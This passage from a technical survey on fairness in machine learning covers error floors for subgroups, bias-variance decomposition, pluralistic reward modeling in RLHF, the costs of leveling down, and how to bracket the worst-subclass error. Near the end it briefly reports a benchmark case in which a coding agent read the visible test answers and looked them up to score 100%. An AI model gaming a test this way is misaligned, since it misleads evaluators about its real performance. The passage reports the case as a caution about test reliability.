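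A bad model can pass the same test. A model that always answers "negative" has an error of 84% on A and 66% on B, and reweighting the population to match B also gives an error of 66%. As Pfohl and colleagues warn, the test can show that a gap comes from the mix of inputs, but not that the classifier is good.

Groups may also differ only in how common a condition is. In the earlier example, each case is a single reading, with mean 0 for red and 2 for blue. If blue makes up half of the patients at one clinic and 5% at another, the best cuts are 1.00 and 2.47, and the Bayes errors are 15.9% and 4.0%. The floor is 15.9% whether the clinic is visible or hidden, because a single cut at 1.00 gives that error at both clinics. But with the clinic hidden, a classifier that reaches the floor has about four times the necessary error at the second clinic. The floor doesn't show this loss because it describes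 only the worst group.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts that call for different remedies. Consider one input, and imagine training the same learner on many random training sets of the same size. The learner's main prediction is the answer it gives most often. For zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, the parts are

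- noise, $N$: how often the optimal answer is wrong
- bias, $B$: 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal answer, and 0 otherwise
- variance, $V$: how often the learner's answer differs from its main prediction.

If two groups differ mainly in noise, the remedy is to measure more variables. A difference in bias calls for a more flexible model, and a difference in variance calls for more training data. Adding data often narrowed the gaps in their experiments.

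The three parts do not simply add up, however. Let $r$ be the share of training sets that lead the learner to the optimal answer. The learner is wrong when it gives the optimal answer and that answer is wrong, or when it gives the other answer and the optimal one is right:

$$e = rN + (1-r)(1-N) = (2r-1)N + (1-r).$$

The last term, $1-r$, is the contribution of bias and variance. It equals $V$ if the main prediction is optimal and $1-V$ if it is not. The first term is the noise multiplied by $2r-1$, a factor that depends on the learner. For $N = 10\%$:

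| Training sets that lead to the optimal answer | Noise term | Bias and variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | −10% | 100% | 90% |

Chen and colleagues average these terms over a group's inputs to get the group's error. The average noise term equals the group's Bayes error if the learner always gives the optimal answer, but usually not otherwise.

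This causes a problem when they compare two models. They say in their main text that the noise terms cancel in such a comparison because noise is independent of the model, which is true for squared error but not for zero-one loss. Suppose that the noise is 20% everywhere in one group and zero in the other. A learner that always gives the optimal answer has a gap of 20 points between the groups. A learner that reaches the optimal answer from only half of all training sets has an expected error of 50% on both groups, so its gap is zero. For each learner, bias and variance contribute equally to both groups, so the entire 20-point difference between the two learners' gaps comes from the noise terms. They do acknowledge in their supplement that the factor can keep noise terms from canceling between groups.

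Under Proposition 1 in the paper, a model can have the same expected error on two groups with different average noise terms only if it has additional information or more bias or variance than the Bayes-optimal classifier. This is because equal errors require differences in bias or variance to offset the difference in noise, and the optimal classifier has neither.

For zero-one loss, the result is clearer in terms of the Bayes errors $b_0$ and $b_1$, which do not depend on the learner. Suppose a classifier has the same error $e$ on two groups. Since $e$ is at least $b_0$ and at least $b_1$, the group with the lower Bayes error has an error at least $|b_0 - b_1|$ above the lowest it could have had. If the other group's error was already as low as possible, closing the gap only raises the first group's error, which is leveling down.

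Equal expected errors also don't guarantee that any particular model has the same error on each group. If half of all training sets produce a model that fails on women and the other half produce one that fails on men, the expected errors can be equal even though every model has a large gap in error between the two groups.

Missing data can make the Bayes errors differ between groups. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that when groups had different patterns of missing values, the unfairness inherent in the data increased and existing fairness methods became much less effective. In such cases, filling in the records may help more than changing the model.

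### Equal measurement noise can still favor one group

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show that measurement noise can cause a gap between groups even when it is equal for everyone. They study regression, in which the task is to predict a number $y$. In their main example, $y$ equals a hidden trait $z$, but the predictor's only input is $x = z + u$, where $u$ is random noise with variance 1 for everyone. The trait is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 0.5 in the green group, and with mean 4 and variance 1 in the orange group. Green is twice as common as orange.

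Noise makes extreme readings less trustworthy, so the best-fitting line pulls predictions toward the overall mean, which is 2. With unlimited data, the line is

$$\hat y = \tfrac{8}{11}x + \tfrac{6}{11}.$$

On average, it overestimates green by 0.27 and underestimates orange by 0.55. If the group is visible, the predictor can pull each prediction toward that group's own mean instead. The formulas in the paper give the first two rows of this table, and the best separate lines give the third:

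| Predictor | Mean squared error, green | Mean squared error, orange |
|---|---|---|
| One line, group hidden | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Group added as an input | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| A separate line for each group | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last row is the lowest squared error any predictor can reach on each group, because all the distributions are normal. Letting the predictor see group membership almost halves the worst-group error, from 0.90 to 0.50, but it can't eliminate the gap between the groups, because Orange varies more and so is harder to predict from a noisy reading.

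Group membership is useful only because the predictor's input is a noisy version of $z$. If the input were $z$ itself, the group would be irrelevant, since $y = z$ for everyone.

However, when the predictor uses the group, as in the second row, its average prediction for an orange person is 1.8 higher than for a green person with exactly the same trait. Khani and Liang also simulated a population in which the groups had come to have the same mean. The predictor that ignored groups immediately had no difference between them in average over- or underestimation. For the predictor that used groups, the difference shrank only as new data outweighed the old.

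They also added noise to real datasets. The noise widened the gap in squared error between racial groups in crime data, where the groups' features had very different means and variances, but not between male and female law students, whose features were similar.

### One predictor for many overlapping groups

An optimal classifier that sees membership is optimal for every group at once, but no one knows this classifier in practice. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, study how closely a learner can approach a weaker goal, using a formal setting due to Rothblum and Yona. Given a list of groups and a benchmark class $F$, the learner must find one predictor $f$ such that, for every group $g$,

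$$e_g(f) \le \min_{h \in F} e_g(h) + \epsilon.$$

The best classifier in $F$ may differ from group to group, and a person may belong to several groups. It may be that no classifier in $F$ meets the goal, so the learner is allowed to return a predictor from outside $F$.

One of their algorithms builds a list of rules, starting with the classifier in $F$ that has the lowest average error on the training data. It then looks for a group on which some classifier $h$ in $F$ beats the current list by more than a set margin, puts the rule "if the case is in this group, use $h$" at the top, and repeats until it finds no such group. A new rule can raise the error on an overlapping group, but the algorithm can later correct this by putting another rule above it. The process must end because each new rule lowers the average training error by at least the margin times the group's share of the data.

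The list is simple but needs a lot of data. Let $n_g$ be the number of training cases in group $g$ and $\gamma$ the smallest group's share of the data. Let $D$ be the logarithm of the number of classifiers times the number of groups. Up to constants, the excess error on each group is at most:

| Method | Excess error | With $n_g = 10{,}000$, $\gamma = 1\%$, $D = 18$ |
|---|---|---|
| List of rules | $(D/\gamma n_g)^{1/3}$ | 56 points |
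| Randomized predictor | $(D/n_g)^{1/2}$ | 4 points |
| Majority vote, if $F$ contains a perfect classifier for every group | $D/n_g$ | 0.2 points |

$D = 18$ corresponds to about a million classifiers and a hundred groups. The constants are large, so only the comparison between the rows is meaningful. The randomized predictor learns from each group about as fast as it would if that group were specified in advance, but Tosh and Hsu do not know whether any of their algorithms can be made computationally efficient in general.

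These results apply only partly to hidden stratification. The groups must be recognizable from the inputs, but an input that identified the subclass would also determine the label. Hard subclasses are the ones that inputs do not identify, so recognizable groups can only approximate them. These approximate groups contain both labels, and their guarantee is relative to the best error in $F$, which may still be high.

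### When people prefer opposite answers

Conflicts between groups also arise in chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Predicting a preference is a classification task whose label is the preferred response, and populations of users are groups that contain both labels.

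Suppose two populations see the same prompts and response pairs but prefer opposite responses on a share $s$ of them. If the reward model's input doesn't identify the population, each prediction on a disputed pair is wrong for one of the two. Their error rates therefore add up to at least $s$, and the higher one is at least $s/2$. If everyone agrees on the other pairs, a model can reach $s/2$ by matching each population's preference on half of the disputed pairs. If the input did identify the population, the higher error rate could be zero.

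Ordinary training minimizes average error, which favors the larger population. If $s$ is 30% and one population supplies ten times as many comparisons as the other, average error is lowest when the model always predicts the majority's label. The majority's error is then zero and the minority's is 30%, twice the 15% floor that an even split of the disputes would reach.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, presented an early impossibility result for such cases. With two populations, their first lemma says that the pooled reward parameters $\phi^*$ differ from those of population $u$ by at least

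$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{(1-\eta_u)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_v)}{4D},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the share of $u$ in the data, $D$ limits the size of the features, and $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the two populations' preference distributions. The mismatch comes from averaging, because the pooled model learns a weighted mixture of the two. A smaller population has less weight, so its minimum mismatch is larger.

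The lemma rules out matching both reward functions exactly, but a model can still predict correctly which response each population prefers. If 90% of one population and 60% of the other prefer the same response, a pooled model matches neither percentage but still picks the response that most people in each population prefer. The lowest achievable error rises only when the two majorities prefer different responses.

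Their experiments with preferences simulated by GPT-4 show that much of the damage came from imbalance. A single reward model had these accuracies:

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The balanced model had a worst-group error of 33.2%, so the lowest worst-group error this kind of reward model can reach is at most 33.2%, apart from sampling error. At 10:1, the worst-group error was 58.0%. At least 24.8 points of that were excess error, which a model without access to the user's identity could have avoided.

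The MaxMin method groups users by their preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains one chatbot to maximize the lowest group's reward. In one test, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. This worked because the two wishes were compatible. If one group had wanted long reviews and the other short ones, no single chatbot could have satisfied both.

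More recent methods often condition on the user or the group. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) distinguishes methods that use information about annotators from those that represent a reward as a distribution. A distribution can show that people disagree about a response, but not which side the current user is on, so it cannot lower the floor by itself. *PAFO* (2026) gives its reward model the user's history. It first trains on everyone's comparisons, which tends to produce a model of the majority's preferences, then trains a copy further on data from a minority group. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead gives each annotator a personal mixture of a few shared reward functions.

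These methods need data that developers often lack. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Shirali and colleagues showed that even finding the single policy with the highest average reward across user types may require knowing which annotator made each comparison.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies multi-group learning to this problem. Its simplest example has two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed way of choosing between the responses, random or not, has an average value of 1/2, while a policy that depends on the user's type can achieve 1.

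Their algorithm, GLHF, learns one policy for many overlapping groups from a single comparison per user. It compares the policy's value to each group with that of the best fixed lottery for the group, meaning the best single set of probabilities for choosing among the responses. The ratio of the lottery's value to the policy's is called distortion, and 1 means that the policy matches the lottery. With enough data, the distortion for every group is at most

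$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. This is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$ and 2.07 for $\beta = 4$. The bound rises with $\beta$ because perfectly consistent choices reveal which response someone prefers but not how strongly. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the policy is allowed to give, the distortion approaches 1 for any fixed $\beta$.

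Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups. GLHF's average worst-group distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that learned one lottery for everyone. Choosing a coffee uniformly at random scored 1.12, so it served the worst-off group better than the standard method did. The simulated choices always followed the ratings, apart from ties. That corresponds to infinite $\beta$, where the bound gives no guarantee, so GLHF's low distortion does not follow from the theorem.

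A low distortion doesn't mean everyone in a group is satisfied, because even the best lottery is poor for a group whose members disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models conditioned on explicit groups need checks for amplified stereotypes. Suppose $s$ is 30% and a visible group label correctly indicates the preferences of 80% of each population. Using the label lowers the floor from 15% to 6%, because the model is wrong on disputed pairs only for the 20% whose label is wrong. But it is wrong on every disputed pair for those people, so their error is 30%, twice what it would be if the model ignored the label and split the disputes evenly.

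## Which subgroup gaps can be closed, and at what cost

Lowering the worst error, closing the gaps between subclasses and keeping the average error low are three separate aims. Closing the gaps alone is easy, because in a task with two labels, a coin toss has an error of 50% on every subclass. The floor on worst-subclass error allows equal errors but limits how low they can be.

### The cost of each aim in one example

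In the red and blue example, Red and Blue-near overlap between 1 and 2, Blue-far lies well away from both, and no classifier has a worst-subclass error below 25%. Suppose that Red makes up 50% of the population, Blue-near 5% and Blue-far 45%:

| Rule | Red | Blue-near | Blue-far | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average (cut at 2) | 0% | 50% | 0% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Minimax (cut at 1.5) | 25% | 25% | 0% | 13.75% | 25% |
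| Equal errors at the floor | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first rule predicts "red" throughout the overlap, where red cases are ten times as common as blue ones, so all its mistakes fall on Blue-near. Moving the cut down to 1.5 shifts mistakes onto Red. Each point removed from Blue-near's error adds a point to Red's, which raises the average error by 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 points. Lowering the worst error by 25 points raises the average error by 11.25 points.

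This shift closes the gap between Red and Blue-near. The gap between those two and Blue-far remains, because Red and Blue-near cannot both have errors below 25%. Making all three errors equal means deliberately misclassifying at least a quarter of Blue-far, which adds another 11.25 points to the average error. Closing a gap this way, by raising the better-off group's error without lowering any other group's, is called leveling down.

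A classifier that reaches $H^*$ has equal errors on all the binding subclasses, the ones with positive weight in the least favorable population. Shifting error between these subclasses is enough to close the gaps among them. If another subclass has a lower error, raising it to match doesn't help the subclasses with the highest error.

A limit on the size of the gap does not distinguish shifting error from leveling down. Let $\delta$ be the largest allowed difference in error between any two of the three subclasses. For $\delta$ between 0 and 50 points, the lowest possible average error is

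$$25\% - 0.45\,\delta.$$

This is a straight line, with no kink at the 25-point gap below which the worst error stops falling. The limit on the gap doesn't guarantee a low worst error. Errors of 25%, 25% and 5% on Red, Blue-near and Blue-far have a gap of 20 points and an average of 16%. Errors of 15%, 35% and 15% have the same gap and average, but the worst error is ten points higher. If Red made up slightly more than half of the population, the second set would have the lower average, and a developer who minimized average error under this limit would end up with it.

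### When equality raises every error

Equal errors can cost more than this, because the errors of an easy subclass may be impossible to raise separately. Suppose that every Red case gives reading 1, every Blue-B case gives reading 2, and Blue-A cases give each reading half of the time. If a classifier answers "blue" at reading 1 with probability $q$ and "red" at reading 2 with probability $r$, then

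$$e_{\text{Red}} = q, \qquad e_{\text{Blue-A}} = \frac{1-q+r}{2}, \qquad e_{\text{Blue-B}} = r.$$

With $q = 1/3$ and $r = 0$, the errors are 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the floor is 1/3. Equal errors require $q = r$, which makes the error on Blue-A 1/2, so every classifier with equal errors has error 1/2 on every subclass, no better than a coin toss. Raising the error on Blue-B also raises it on Blue-A, which shares its reading.

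Diana and colleagues found a similar pattern in COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida. They predicted whether a person would reoffend within two years and defined groups by race and by sex. Their minimax model had a highest group error of about 32.5%, with other groups as low as 29.5%. A model trained for equal errors had 38% to 39% on every group. These are errors on the training data, and neither algorithm is sure to find the best classifier, so a better search might find equal errors below 38%, though not below the true minimax error. In a regression task, predicting bicycle rentals in Seoul, they could solve the optimization exactly. There, requiring equal errors across the seasons raised the error in winter and autumn and had no other effect.

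A model with equal error on every group can't have a lower error on any group than a minimax model, because the equal error is at least the floor and no group's error in a minimax model is above the floor.

### When one region is harder than the rest

The first theorem in *No-Free-Fairness*, which Khoat Than published in June 2026, gives a lower bound on the average error of any rule that has equal errors inside and outside an inherently difficult region of the input space. The bound is the error inside the region of $h^*$, the rule with the lowest average error of all. No rule can do better than $h^*$ there, because a rule's answers inside the region don't restrict its answers outside it. A rule with equal errors inside and outside has that same error on average, so its average error is at least that of $h^*$ inside the region. The paper's bound for limited model classes has the same form,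 and the rest of its proof is the same, but it uses the lowest error that the model class can reach on the region instead of the error of $h^*$ there.

Suppose that the region holds 20% of the population and that the lowest possible errors are 30% inside it and 5% outside. The lowest possible average error is then 10%. Making the errors equal raises the average to at least 30%, because the error outside has to rise from 5% to at least 30%. The whole increase comes from leveling down, which benefits nobody inside the region. A developer can change the answers inside the region without changing any others, so the paper's conclusion that one group's outcomes cannot improve without affecting another's when groups differ in difficulty doesn't follow here.

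The theorem does not apply to overlapping subclasses. Blue-near is not a region, because it shares the interval from 1 to 2 with Red. The rule with the lowest average error has 50% error on Blue-near, so the theorem would imply that any rule with equal errors has an average error of at least 50%. But the equal-error rule in the table above has an average error of 25%.

Than measures disparity by a ratio because a difference can hide disproportionate harm. Errors of 51% and 50% differ by one point, as do errors of 2% and 1%, but in the second case one group has twice the error of the other. Neither the ratio nor the difference shows whether a change to a model has made both groups better off.

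### The best possible accuracy under a fairness limit

For groups that contain both labels, Wang and colleagues, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, ask how accurate any classifier can be if the gaps between groups must stay within set limits. They call the answer, as a function of the limits, the fairness Pareto frontier. The limits can apply to

- statistical parity: how often each group receives a given prediction
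- equalized odds: how often cases with the same true label receive a given prediction in each group
- overall accuracy.

The maximum is over all classifiers on the given inputs, so the frontier depends on the data, not on the model class or training method. When the limits have no effect, the maximum equals 1 minus the Bayes error. The straight line in the red and blue example is the same kind of frontier, with subclasses in place of groups.

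Searching over every classifier is impossible, but accuracy and all three gaps depend only on the probability of each prediction for each combination of group and true label. With two groups and two labels, these probabilities form a table of eight entries, with one row per combination. But many such tables do not correspond to any classifier. For instance, if the inputs contain no information about group or label, every row must be the same.

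Blackwell's work on comparing experiments shows which tables are possible. Imagine a gambler with a choice of $k$ bets, where bet $i$ pays $a_i(s, y)$ if the case belongs to group $s$ and has label $y$. The gambler cannot do better on average by seeing only the classifier's prediction $\hat y$ than by seeing the inputs $X$ it came from:

$$\sum_{\hat y}\max_i \sum_{s,y} a_i(s,y)\,P(s,y,\hat y)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \sum_{s,y} a_i(s,y)\,P(s,y \mid X)\Big].$$

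A table comes from some classifier if and only if it passes this test for every set of bets.

There are infinitely many tests, so the algorithm of Wang and colleagues adds them one at a time. It finds the most accurate table that meets the fairness limits, searches for the set of bets on which that table fails most badly, adds that test and repeats. Using only some of the tests lets in some impossible tables, so the result is an upper bound on the frontier if the estimated probabilities are accurate. Any classifier that meets the limits gives a lower bound. Without Blackwell's tests, the upper bound was useless because it was close to 100% accuracy at every limit on equalized odds.

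With the tests, the bounds nearly met on two standard datasets, COMPAS and the Adult census dataset. Wang and colleagues started from a classifier close to the best possible and applied two existing fairness methods. Reduction builds the fairness limit into training, and FairProjection adjusts a trained model's predictions. The accuracy of both came close to the upper bound over a range of limits on equalized odds, so better algorithms could gain little more accuracy on these data. The experiment treated each dataset as the entire population, using the same records for training and testing, so it does not measure how much accuracy the methods lose when they learn from a limited sample.

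Missing values lowered the frontier in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They erased each input with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women in Adult and African-American defendants in COMPAS, and always 10% for men and Caucasian defendants, then filled each gap with the most common value. As more of one group's data disappeared, both the estimated frontier and the accuracy of Reduction fell, because the fairness limit restricts how much the model's results can differ between the better-recorded group and the other. Part of the drop may come from filling the gaps, which hides which values were missing. Adding a flag for missing values could raise the frontier and would not lower it.

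### Removing a gap from the predictions

Some fairness methods try to give two groups the same average prediction, which is different from giving them the same error rate. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculated the minimum cost of doing so. Let the two groups have shares $p_0$ and $p_1$, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average predictions that the best predictor makes for them, and let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in group membership that the inputs explain. Removing the whole difference raises the mean squared error by at least

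$$\frac{p_0\, p_1\, \Delta^2}{R^2}.$$

To derive the formula above, let $q$ be the probability, given the inputs, that a person belongs to group 1. The gap in average predictions is proportional to the covariance between the predictions and $q$. The adjustment that removes the gap with the smallest average squared change to the predictions shifts each one in proportion to $q - p_1$, and the formula gives that average squared change. Removing only half of the gap requires a quarter of it. Removing the whole gap never requires a larger average squared change than giving everyone the same average prediction.

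Suppose the groups are equally large and $\Delta$ is 0.1. If the inputs identify the group, shifting every prediction by 0.05 removes the gap at a cost of 0.0025. If the inputs explain only 5% of the variance in membership, the minimum cost is 0.05, twenty times as much, because the adjustment cannot target the groups precisely.

Removing such a gap can raise both groups' errors even when those errors are already equal. Suppose 90% of one visible group and 10% of another are positive. Predicting those rates gives both groups a squared error of 0.09, and predicting each group's more common label gives both an error rate of 10%. Predicting 50% for everyone removes the gap of 0.8 between the groups' average predictions but raises the squared error to 0.25 in both groups. This increase of 0.16 is exactly the minimum in the formula.

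In one test, Hounzinhin and colleagues trained a network to predict whether pupils would answer their next mathematics question correctly. Pupils eligible for financial support answered correctly 8.2 percentage points less often than others, and the network predicted a gap of 4.8 points. Adjusting its predictions removed nearly all of the predicted gap but raised the squared error by 0.021 on average. An automated tutor that used the adjusted predictions would overestimate the pupils who were behind and could offer them too little help.

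### Minimax fairness or equality?

The argument for minimax fairness is that it helps the worst-off group as much as possible without harming any group just to make groups equal. Strict equality can require such harm even when it benefits nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) develops this objection with a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more Black patients whose risk is uncertain, accepting more false alarms, until further changes would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, they can close it only by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more white patients' cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

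Developers may close a gap by lowering the better-served group's performance without intending to. Requiring equal recall, the share of true cases that a model catches, doesn't set how high that recall must be. Suppose recall is 90% in one group and 70% in the other. Raising the second to 90% means reversing some fairly confident predictions. Bringing both to 80% means reversing only uncertain ones, which usually reduces accuracy less, so maximizing accuracy under this requirement tends to produce the second result. The second group's recall rises ten points, but the first group's loss doesn't cause that gain.

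Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with slightly larger decision trees. Under each of three fairness measures, the worse-off group improved and the better-off group got worse. Developers often report only the difference between groups, which hides such losses. They also cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group.

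Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection to leveling down draws on philosophy. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, so neither has a reason to value a loss that helps nobody. Pluralist egalitarians value both equality in itself and welfare, so they can reject leveling down when the loss outweighs the gain in equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that leveling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people it harms and wastes a chance to address the causes of inequality. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) warn that enforcing equal error rates makes models worse for groups whose cases are easier to predict. Raising performance in the other groups may take better data as well as more data.

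There are also arguments for requiring equal error rates. Anyone with a table of error rates can check whether they are equal, whereas checking minimax fairness requires knowing what other models could achieve. Under minimax fairness, a developer who neglected a group could therefore claim that its high error was unavoidable. Requiring equality also gives developers a reason to collect better data, since that is how they can comply without making the model worse for other groups. And a loss to a better-off group is not always leveling down, because when the number of jobs is fixed, fewer offers to one group can mean more offers to another.

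But a rule about equality does not ensure that anyone benefits. As *No-Free-Fairness* notes, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule requires the lower of two groups' selection rates to be at least 80% of the higher. An employer that selects 50% of one group and 30% of another could satisfy it by cutting the first rate to 37.5%, without hiring anyone else from the second group. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equality measures as a warning that a system may be harming one group more than another, but object to using these measures to choose which model to deploy.

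Minimax fairness gives the worst-off group absolute priority, however much this raises the error for everyone else. In the red and blue example, the minimax rule misclassifies ten Red cases for every Blue-near case it corrects. Minimax fairness also doesn't require minimizing error for groups that are not worst off. The rule with 25% error on all three subclasses is a minimax rule, as is the cut at 1.5, even though the first needlessly misclassifies a quarter of Blue-far. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) addresses this by minimizing the highest error first, then the next highest, and so on. In the example, this selects errors of 25%, 25% and 0%.

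Diana and colleagues give an algorithm for a compromise, which is to set a maximum error for every group and minimize the average error within that limit. In the red and blue example, a maximum of 30% allows a cut at 1.6, with an average error of 11.5% instead of 13.75%. No classifier can meet a maximum of 20%, because the lowest achievable worst-group error is 25%. The method can also limit false positives alone. A minimax target would be pointless there, because a model that never predicts "positive" has no false positives. On COMPAS, the average error was 39% when every group was allowed a false positive rate of up to 5%, and 44% when no false positives were allowed.

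Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend similar limits, called minimum rate constraints. A hospital could, for example, require a recall of at least 85% in every group, which gives developers no reason to lower recall for a group already above that level. Hounzinhin and colleagues tested a comparable rule in a simulated tutoring system. Forcing the predicted gap between two groups to zero narrowed the targeted gap in all 24 settings where group membership affected learning, but it lowered one group's knowledge in 23 of them. Another controller targeted the knowledge gap and could not let either group's predicted average fall. It narrowed the gap by raising the knowledge of the group that was behind. This took 9% to 14% more help in total, and simply giving that group extra help worked about as well or better.

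### Measuring each group against its own best

A high error can reflect a hard group rather than a bad model. Suppose that the lowest possible errors on two groups are 30% and 5%, and a developer has two models:

| Model | Hard group | Easy group | Worst error | Worst excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 30% | 20 points |
| B | 31% | 6% | 31% | 1 point |

Minimizing the worst error selects A, which is one point better on the hard group but 19 points worse on the easy one. An alternative is to subtract each group's own best error first and minimize the largest remainder. This selects B. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this method minimax regret optimization, where regret means excess error or loss:

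$$\min_{f \in F}\ \max_g\ \Big[e_g(f) - \min_{h \in F} e_g(h)\Big].$$

They show the difference with a small regression problem. In one group the value is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6. The worst group's squared error is 0.29 for a prediction of 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so a method that minimizes the worst error chooses 0.6. But most of that error is unavoidable noise in the second group. If each group's error is instead measured relative to the better of the two predictions for that group, the worst excess error is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6. The larger of the distances to the groups' true averages, 0.1 and 0.5, is also smaller for 0.3.

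The two clinics from the previous section, whose lowest possible errors are 15.9% and 4.0%, give a less extreme example. With the clinic hidden, the minimax cut gives both an error of 15.9%. A cut at about 1.54 minimizes the worst excess and gives errors of roughly 19% and 7%, each about 3.4 points above that clinic's lowest possible error.

Excess error can also lead to a worse choice. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, three models have these errors:

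| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 60 points |
| B | 50% | 90% | 50 points |
| C | 51% | 40% | 51 points |

Minimizing excess selects B, although C is 50 points better on group 2 and only one point worse on group 1. This happens because excess on group 1 is measured against A, which has 0% error there but fails completely on group 2. Minimizing the worst error selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

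Another weakness is that developers have to estimate every group's best error. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) does this by training a separate model for each group alongside the shared one. A small group's separate model may be poor, which makes the group look harder than it is and hides errors that better training could remove. Agarwal and Zhang's guarantee shows how much data this can take. For bounded losses, the trained model's worst excess is at most the lowest possible worst excess plus a term of order $B/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training cases and $B$ is about 100 if the smallest group makes up 1% of the data. Even with a million cases, this term is about 0.1, ignoring constants. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) offers another objective, which adapts to unknown noise levels and, for squared loss, has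 the same aim as minimizing the worst excess.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) extends the idea to groups that do not appear in the training data but could have arisen in the same way. Subtracting a group's best achievable error is ethically problematic even when that error is estimated perfectly. If a hospital records one group's symptoms badly, that group's best achievable error is high, and subtracting it treats the records as if they could not be improved and hides a disadvantage that the raw error would show.

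If each subclass has a single label and the model class contains every constant predictor, the best error on each subclass alone is zero. Excess error then equals error, so the lowest worst-subclass excess error equals the lowest worst-subclass error.

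## Estimating the floor from data

A test set gives the error rates of one classifier, but the floor depends on every classifier in $F$, so nobody can read it off an error table. It can still be bracketed. For any classifier $f$ in $F$ and any weights $w$ on the subclasses,

$$B(w) \le H^* \le H(F) \le W(f).$$

The upper end, $W(f)$, is the worst-subclass error of a trained model and is easy to measure. The lower end, $B(w)$, is harder to measure because it is the Bayes error of a population that contains the subclasses in proportions $w$.

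### The bracketing procedure

With subclass labels, the procedure is:

1. Split the data into a training part, an estimation part and a test part.
2. Train a model with group DRO on the training part. Group DRO keeps a weight for each subclass and raises it when that subclass has a high loss. Save the final weights.
3. Measure the model's error on each subclass in the test part. The highest rate is the upper end of the bracket.
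4. Mix the subclasses of the estimation part in the proportions given by the weights, and estimate the Bayes error for predicting the superclass in this mixture. This is the lower end.
5. Compare the two ends.

In the earlier example, each case is a single reading, with mean 0 for red and 2 for blue, and the floor is 15.9%. If training returns a slightly misplaced cut at 1.1, the errors are 13.6% on red and 18.4% on blue. With weights of 60% on red and 40% on blue, the Bayes error is 15.4%, so the floor lies between 15.4% and 18.4%, and further training can lower the worst error by at most 3 points. With weights of 95% and 5%, the lower end would be only 4.0%.

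Poor weights widen the bracket, but it remains valid. This matters because group DRO's weights depend on loss rather than mistakes, so they may be far from the least favorable ones. A developer can search for better weights, but should then estimate the final Bayes error on data not used in the search, because the highest of many noisy estimates is probably too high.

In step 4, the number of cases in a subclass limits the size of the mixture. If a subclass has 200 cases and a weight of 50%, the mixture can contain only 400 different cases. Copying the rare cases to get a larger mixture ruins any method based on nearest neighbors, because the nearest neighbor of a copied case is its own copy, which always has the same label.

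A bracket may be wide because the model has a large excess, the model class lacks a good classifier, the weights are poor, or the estimate of the Bayes error is loose. If the lower end exceeds the upper end by more than sampling error, one of the measurements is wrong.

The upper end is only as reliable as the test data. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated prediction tasks for which the exact Bayes error can be calculated. In one, a model reads a short memo about a company and predicts whether it will default. When a coding agent could see the test answers, it wrote a program that looked them up and scored 100% on 500 cases. Judged against the true probabilities, the program's accuracy was 96.1%, below the best possible 97.5%. Without the answer file, the program scored 83.8%. A worst-subclass error of zero from such a program would not be evidence about the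 floor.

### Why a failed search is not a lower bound

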